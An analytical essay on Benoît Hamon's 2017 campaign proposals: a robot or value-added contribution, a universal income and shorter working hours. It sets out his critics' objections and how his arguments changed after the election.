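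A hypothetical firm with 10 million euros of value added and 6 million of wages would pay 2.4 million in contributions if the rate were 40% of wages. If machines replaced half the workforce, wages would fall to 3 million and contributions to 1.2 million. A 24% charge on value added would bring in 2.4 million before and after the change. The firm could still save on wages by automating, but not on contributions.

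Nobody would have to define a robot under this system, but it would affect more than automation. A power company with expensive equipment and few employees would pay more than it does now, even if it had never replaced a worker with a machine. Fondation Concorde's complaint that the robot tax would raise the cost of investment applies here too.

In the final programme, the charge became a "social contribution on robots", which would go into the job-creation fund and pay to train workers for the new jobs. Firms that added staff while automating would be exempt.

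This version does need a definition of a robot. Kyrou and Moulier Boutang describe how the Japanese insurer Fukoku Mutual announced in late 2016 that it would replace 34 employees with IBM software, which involved no physical robot, at an initial cost of 1.6 million euros. A levy on industrial robot arms would apply to car factories but not to the insurer, while a levy on all labour-saving software would cover spreadsheets. Tax officials could try to count the workers replaced instead, but they would have to know how many people the firm would have employed without the machine.

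The exemption creates another problem, because automation often eliminates jobs at firms other than the one that automates. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found in *Competing with Robots* (2020) that French manufacturers that bought robots tended to add staff, while their competitors shrank and employment across the industry fell. Hamon's levy would have spared many of the firms whose robots were displacing workers at their competitors.

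Institut Montaigne declined to estimate the revenue because the exemption removed so many firms and Hamon had not said how he would calculate the charge. It also understood that some of the money would go to the universal income, leaving less for the fund. The communist site Initiative communiste argued that extra profits from robots are temporary and cannot support a lasting substitute for wages. It based this on Marx's theory that only human labour creates surplus value, but the practical point doesn't depend on that theory, because prices fall and the extra profit shrinks once competitors buy the same machines.

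The fund would have to be very large to prevent the scarcity Hamon predicted. Replacing three million jobs at 20,000 euros a year each, roughly the cost of a minimum-wage job, would take 60 billion euros a year. Retraining is cheaper, but it helps only if employers have vacancies for the people retrained. The fund makes more sense as help for workers who have to change jobs than as a response to a permanent shortage of work.

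### Shorter hours instead of a universal income

Some of Hamon's sharpest critics on the left accepted for the sake of argument that robots would make work scarce, but rejected the conclusion he drew. In a December 2016 article on the LCR-La Gauche site, the economist Michel Husson disputed the inference that there will not be enough jobs and therefore we need a universal income. One could equally conclude that robots do part of our work, so our working time can fall. This is roughly what happened in the past. A speaker in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* put the working year at nearly 2,900 hours in 1870 and about 1,600 some 120 years later.

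Husson also argued that a decent universal income would require a huge transfer from profits or from existing social protection, and asked why employers would resist that less than they resist shorter hours. A small universal income would be easier to win, but he feared that it would prepare the way for a government that wanted to pay everyone 400 euros and abolish the rest of the welfare state. In 1996, more than twenty years before she signed the letter, Méda had written that sharing work was "infinitely preferable" to separating income from it.

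Hamon wanted both to share work and to separate income from jobs, and argued that the universal income would make shorter hours possible. With some money guaranteed, people in exhausting jobs could choose to work less, and parents could take more time for their children. Under the March rule, a single worker on the SMIC who dropped to four days a week would have lost about 230 euros of net pay and received about 80 more from the universal income. That would have helped, but the *prime d'activité* already made up 38 cents of each euro lost at that level of pay, slightly more than the 35 cents under Hamon's plan. For workers who claimed the *prime*, his reform would have raised their income without reducing what they lost by giving up a day's work. People earning well above 2,200 euros net would have received no help.

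Hamon had a better reason for wanting both shorter hours and a basic income: shorter hours can't help everyone. A student has no full-time week to shorten, and no collective agreement limits the hours of a self-employed delivery rider. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, whom Husson quotes and disagrees with, called work sharing a twentieth-century idea for this reason. Husson wanted to strengthen employment and existing benefits instead, and his urgent measures included a higher minimum wage (SMIC) and minimum benefits for people aged 18 to 25. Hamon's programme of March 2017 included versions of both measures, so by then the two men disagreed mainly about whether the next step should be 750 euros for everyone.

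## A break with the social-democratic view of work

For most of the period after 1945, social democrats in France and the rest of Western Europe expected growth to create jobs, and those jobs to provide nearly everything else people needed. A growing economy needs more workers, and near full employment firms have to compete for them, so pay and conditions improve. In France, contributions on wages also finance much of the social insurance system, and a job gives people colleagues, standing and a sense that they are useful. A government that sees work this way puts growth and full employment first.

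If Hamon's forecast were right, this arrangement would fail in several ways. People without jobs would lose their wages and much of their place in society, and social insurance would lose their contributions. In his debate with Valls on 25 January 2017, Hamon urged the left to "turn its back on the old regime", as The Local reported, and on solutions that had already failed.

He mainly rejected the order of priorities. During the primary he had complained that France was sacrificing its labour code for half a point of growth, and he developed the point in his speech of February 2018. Politicians kept promising jobs and higher wages for the day growth returned, he said, but growth guaranteed neither less unemployment nor less inequality. He also thought employment alone was a poor measure of success. By his figures, Germany had 5% unemployment and 17% of its people in poverty, while France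 had 10% and 14%. A government that turns a poor unemployed person into a poor worker improves its statistics, but the person is still poor. (Poverty rates like these usually compare people with the typical income in their own country, so they say more about inequality than about absolute hardship.)

Hamon still kept much of the social-democratic view. In the same speech he described a satisfying job as one that pays normally, is safe, and gives people self-esteem because they are useful to society, a description most social democrats would have accepted. He praised the founders of Social Security in 1945, wanted unions and employers to negotiate shorter hours without loss of purchasing power, and wanted the law to recognise burn-out as an occupational disease. He told the political scientist Virginie Martin (2019), "I have never been for the end of work," and complained that François Hollande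 had answered him by saying he was not in favour of it.

### How much of it was new

Shorter hours were an old Socialist policy. The Popular Front introduced the 40-hour week in 1936, François Mitterrand's government cut it to 39 hours in 1982, and the Aubry laws reduced it to 35. Hamon told Martin that every Socialist period in government except Hollande's had left behind a universal social gain, such as the 35-hour week or the fifth week of paid holiday. He presumably wanted the universal income to be the next such gain.

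The robot contribution was not new either. Hamon said it was an old Socialist proposal, to charge employers' contributions on value added instead of wages, which he had renamed because a robot tax was easier to picture. He was annoyed when Socialists then told him that it was nonsense and that firms would flee. Income without a job also had a precedent in the RMI, a means-tested benefit that Michel Rocard's government created in 1988 and that the RSA later replaced. Valls had been Rocard's protégé, and Hamon also claimed to belong to the "second left", the current Rocard had led.

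The remaining possible breaks with the social-democratic view are the universal income and the doubt about growth. A payment to every adult was new for a Socialist presidential candidate, but the narrower version of March 2017 looked much more like a larger and more automatic RSA.

Doubts about growth were common among Greens long before 2017, and even Valls noted in his primary programme, *Mon projet pour la France* (2017), that some economists were talking of "secular stagnation", with growth condemned to stay weak. He concluded that France needed a new model of growth, whereas Hamon concluded that it should stop making everything else wait for growth. Hamon's position broke with what Socialist candidates usually told voters, but it concerned his long-term aim more than his plans for his first years in office.

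### Valls and Montebourg object

In a programme chapter titled "A society of work", Valls promised better pay and recognition for workers. In the debate he called universal income a message of "discouragement, of abdication", a remark AFP quoted in *The French ponder 'joie de vivre' in a work-free future*. He also called himself the candidate of the voter's payslip and Hamon the candidate of the tax form.

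The line about the tax form was about cost, but the charge of abdication was more interesting because it would apply even if the money were available. In his programme, Valls argued that a left that accepts defeat in advance is no longer the left. He was convinced France could free itself from mass unemployment, and that digital technology would create occupations nobody could yet name. A government that expects work to run out may stop trying to create any, which would make its forecast partly self-fulfilling.

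This is a good argument against paying people a universal income instead of helping them find jobs. It is weaker against Hamon, who also planned to create jobs. As for the forecast, French employment rose after 2017, as Valls would have expected. But a society of work does little for people whose jobs leave them poor, and Hamon's comparison with Germany was a reasonable reply.

Hamon and Valls were also closer on benefits than their slogans suggested. According to Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Valls had taken up universal income for a time before preferring a "decent income" that would merge the existing minimum benefits. Both therefore wanted to guarantee some income to people without work, though Valls wanted a safety net for those who needed it and Hamon eventually wanted a payment for everyone.

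Arnaud Montebourg had a different worry, that universal income "can very quickly be very liberal", meaning favourable to free markets. He had reason to worry, since the idea had supporters on the right and among free-market economists. Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet, a candidate in the right's primary, supported a universal income combined with a flat-rate income tax. In 1962 the American economist Milton Friedman had proposed replacing other benefits with a negative income tax, which would pay people below a certain income.

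Hamon replied that France would have a universal income and the question now was which one. He wanted to keep social insurance and add to it. That answers the objection to his own plan, but not Husson's fear of what a later government might do with the payment. Montebourg endorsed Hamon after coming third in the first round, so he cannot have thought the danger was reason enough to reject him.

### Gorz, Rifkin and Méda

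Hamon's forecast was much older than his campaign. In *Benoît Hamon and Universal Income* (2017), the Italian Marxist philosopher Antonio Negri recalled that in 1972 the economist Wassily Leontief had compared workers facing computers to horses facing tractors, which first reduced the role of horses in farming and then ended it.

The American writer Jeremy Rifkin popularised a similar forecast in *The End of Work*, which appeared in French in 1996. He expected information technology to destroy jobs in services as well as industry, and recommended a shorter working week and more paid work in non-profit organisations. Hamon's programme closely resembled these proposals, including the jobs in the social economy.

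André Gorz, a philosopher who lived in France, started from the quality of work. According to the economist Jean-Marie Harribey in *Repenser le travail, la valeur et les revenus*, Gorz came to doubt in the 1980s that most workers could ever find meaning in their jobs, because modern production divides tasks so finely. He concluded that they should seek freedom *from* work more than freedom *in* it. Gorz at first rejected an unconditional income, but changed his mind later, when he came to believe that knowledge was replacing hours of labour as the source of economic value.

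The disappearing "value" in the title of Dominique Méda's *Le travail, une valeur en voie de disparition* (1995) is the moral importance that societies attach to work, which she thought too great. Harribey points out that her later surveys, published with Patricia Vendramin in 2013, contradicted the book's conclusions.

Hamon's forecast was closest to Rifkin's, while his complaint that politicians treat employment as the only measure of success was closer to Méda's views. Unlike Gorz, he thought jobs could be made better, and he spent much of his time proposing ways to improve them. Méda publicly supported Hamon in 2017, but in his interview with Martin, Hamon cited forecasts from Oxford University and the OECD and did not name Rifkin, Méda or Gorz.

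In the 2018 speech, Hamon preferred to cite Bill Gates and the heads of Tesla and Facebook, and joked about citing them alongside the Socialist hero Jean Jaurès. This was good tactics, because nobody could accuse Gates of left-wing utopianism, but weaker as evidence, since people who sell technology have an interest in predicting that it will bring sweeping change.

### Does all income come from work?

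In an essay for a collection opposing universal income, Harribey argues that labour produces all economic value, but only once society accepts its results as useful by buying them or deciding to fund them. Wages, profits and benefits are all shares of that value. In his view, a universal income would therefore have to be paid from what people at work produce, because a country has no separate stock of wealth to fund it.

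If a million people left their jobs and lived on the payment, others would still have to grow their food and treat them when they were ill. Society can therefore give a person an income without a job only if other people keep working.

This is correct, but it does not rule out a universal income. Pensions already give millions of people an income without a job, and workers produce what pensioners buy. The practical question is how many people would stop working, and 750 euros a month was too little for most people to live on.

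Hamon's 2018 speech contains a partial reply. He defended his charge on value added by saying that it did not matter whether a person, a machine or an algorithm had created the wealth. Harribey would deny that a machine creates value, but the firm would owe the same amount either way.

Harribey also says that no statistical study has ever shown work disappearing. He thinks people confuse the labour needed to make one item with the total amount of labour. By his figures for France in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, output rose 26-fold and output per hour about 30-fold. Total hours therefore fell by about 13%. Yet the number of jobs rose by 75%, because the average worker's hours halved.

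These figures support Hamon's argument more than Harribey suggests. Over two centuries, technology reduced the total amount of work, though only slightly and very slowly, and France would have ended up with fewer jobs if individual hours had not changed. Harribey favours shorter hours and criticises Van Parijs for assuming that full employment requires growth. That criticism does not apply to Hamon, who also wanted shorter hours.

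Negri welcomed Hamon's proposal for a universal income, but he called the scarcity of work a "defensive" argument for it, because it justifies the income only as protection against job loss. His "offensive" argument was that everyone, employed or not, already takes part in production through the cooperation and knowledge that firms draw on. A decent unconditional income would give all these people, including those who face discrimination because of race or gender, something to fight for together. Harribey would reject this reasoning, since in his essay he attacks theories that locate the source of value outside ordinary production.

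Negri did not expect the proposal to bring down the system, and he thought Emmanuel Macron could well have adopted something similar. Like Montebourg, he believed that the payment alone does not determine whose interests it serves. But he hoped Hamon was attempting a politics "beyond work, against work", and he seems to have read his own views into the campaign. Hamon wanted safer workplaces and stronger collective agreements, which is not a position against work. He did share Negri's interest in power, which became more important in his argument after the election.

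### Hamon's reasons after 2017

Hamon never withdrew the forecast, but he gradually relied on it less. In the 2018 speech he still said that the digital revolution would speed up the decline in society's need for human labour, but he put ecology first. He argued that nobody can repay an ecological debt once species have gone and glaciers have melted, whereas a state can repay or renegotiate its public debt.

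This changed his objection to growth. In 2017 he had mostly argued that growth was unlikely to return, and now he also argued that much of it did harm. If a country deliberately limits its output while productivity keeps rising, it needs fewer hours of work, even if robots don't replace many workers. Ecology can therefore replace predictions about technology as a reason for shorter hours. But it can also increase the need for labour. Hamon told Martin that he wanted to move farms gradually to organic methods, which generally take more work to produce the same amount of food.

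The retirement home, his favourite example in 2018, also had too few workers. Care assistants had told him that they now had to wash a resident in ten minutes instead of twenty or twenty-five. The resident loses some dignity, and the assistant goes home ashamed of her work. In a job like this, working faster can simply mean giving less care. Hamon wanted to hire three to five more people in each home.

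He still linked such exhaustion to unemployment, calling it absurd that some people had no work while others wore themselves out. He mentioned a new agreement that let German metalworkers choose a 28-hour week. But most who did so would lose pay, and the agreement would not necessarily create jobs, since it also let employers offer more 40-hour contracts.

By 2019 autonomy had become his main argument for the universal income. He told Martin that employers resisted the payment less because of the taxes than because of the power it would give each worker. When she raised the objection that employers would cut wages by the same amount, he gave the example of a care assistant who earns 1,300 euros a month and receives 800 more. He argued that the assistant could go part-time without losing anything, so her employer would have to treat her better to keep her.

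With a full universal income of 800 euros, she would have 1,450 euros on half pay, more than her old wage, before any extra tax to finance the scheme. Under the March 2017 rule, a single person in her position would have had only about 1,020 euros. Hamon's argument therefore works only with the expensive version of the universal income.

Hamon's argument that a universal income would give workers bargaining power also depends on their being hard to replace. He expected the payment to create a shortage of labour in sectors that treat people badly, but conceded that this would work less well where employers could easily find other candidates. If machines made work scarce, employers could do so almost everywhere. A universal income would help a little, since unemployed people could also turn down bad offers. Even so, his bargaining argument is most convincing in occupations where workers remain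 hard to replace, and his forecast that work will become scarce is least convincing there.

He was still using the forecast. In the same interview he said the OECD had raised its estimate of job destruction from 9% to 14%, although these figures too were shares of jobs at high risk of automation, not forecasts of jobs lost. In 2020 he devoted a book, *Ce qu'il faut de courage*, to the case for a universal income.

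Génération.s, the party Hamon founded in 2017, later moved further from the original argument. In *Repenser le travail pour mieux vivre* (2024), it presents universal income primarily as a tool of emancipation. It describes the scarcity of work as the usual justification for a robot tax, but objects that this theory assumes the economy otherwise stays the same, when people have to build, maintain and guide the robots. Hamon's own party was now making the old argument about compensation effects. It nevertheless kept a robot contribution to help finance social protection.

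It also proposed a 28-hour week and a job guarantee, which would make the state the employer of last resort for anyone who wanted work. The French trials it cites as a model are based on the principle that many needs remain unmet. If so, there is plenty of useful work to do but a shortage of employers able to pay for it. A job guarantee also restores much of the social-democratic view, because it offers people an income and a place in society through a job.

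Hamon later moved to the social economy. ESS France (2024), which represents a sector with 2.5 million employees, announced his election as its president. In *Un appel à la société civile engagée* (2024), a conversation with the sociologist Jean-Louis Laville and the economist Benjamin Coriat, he said that the capitalist model could not keep growing in a finite world. He wanted managers to judge care workers by the time they spend with people instead of the number they see in a day. He warned of tens of thousands of job losses in associations, but attributed them to cuts in public spending.
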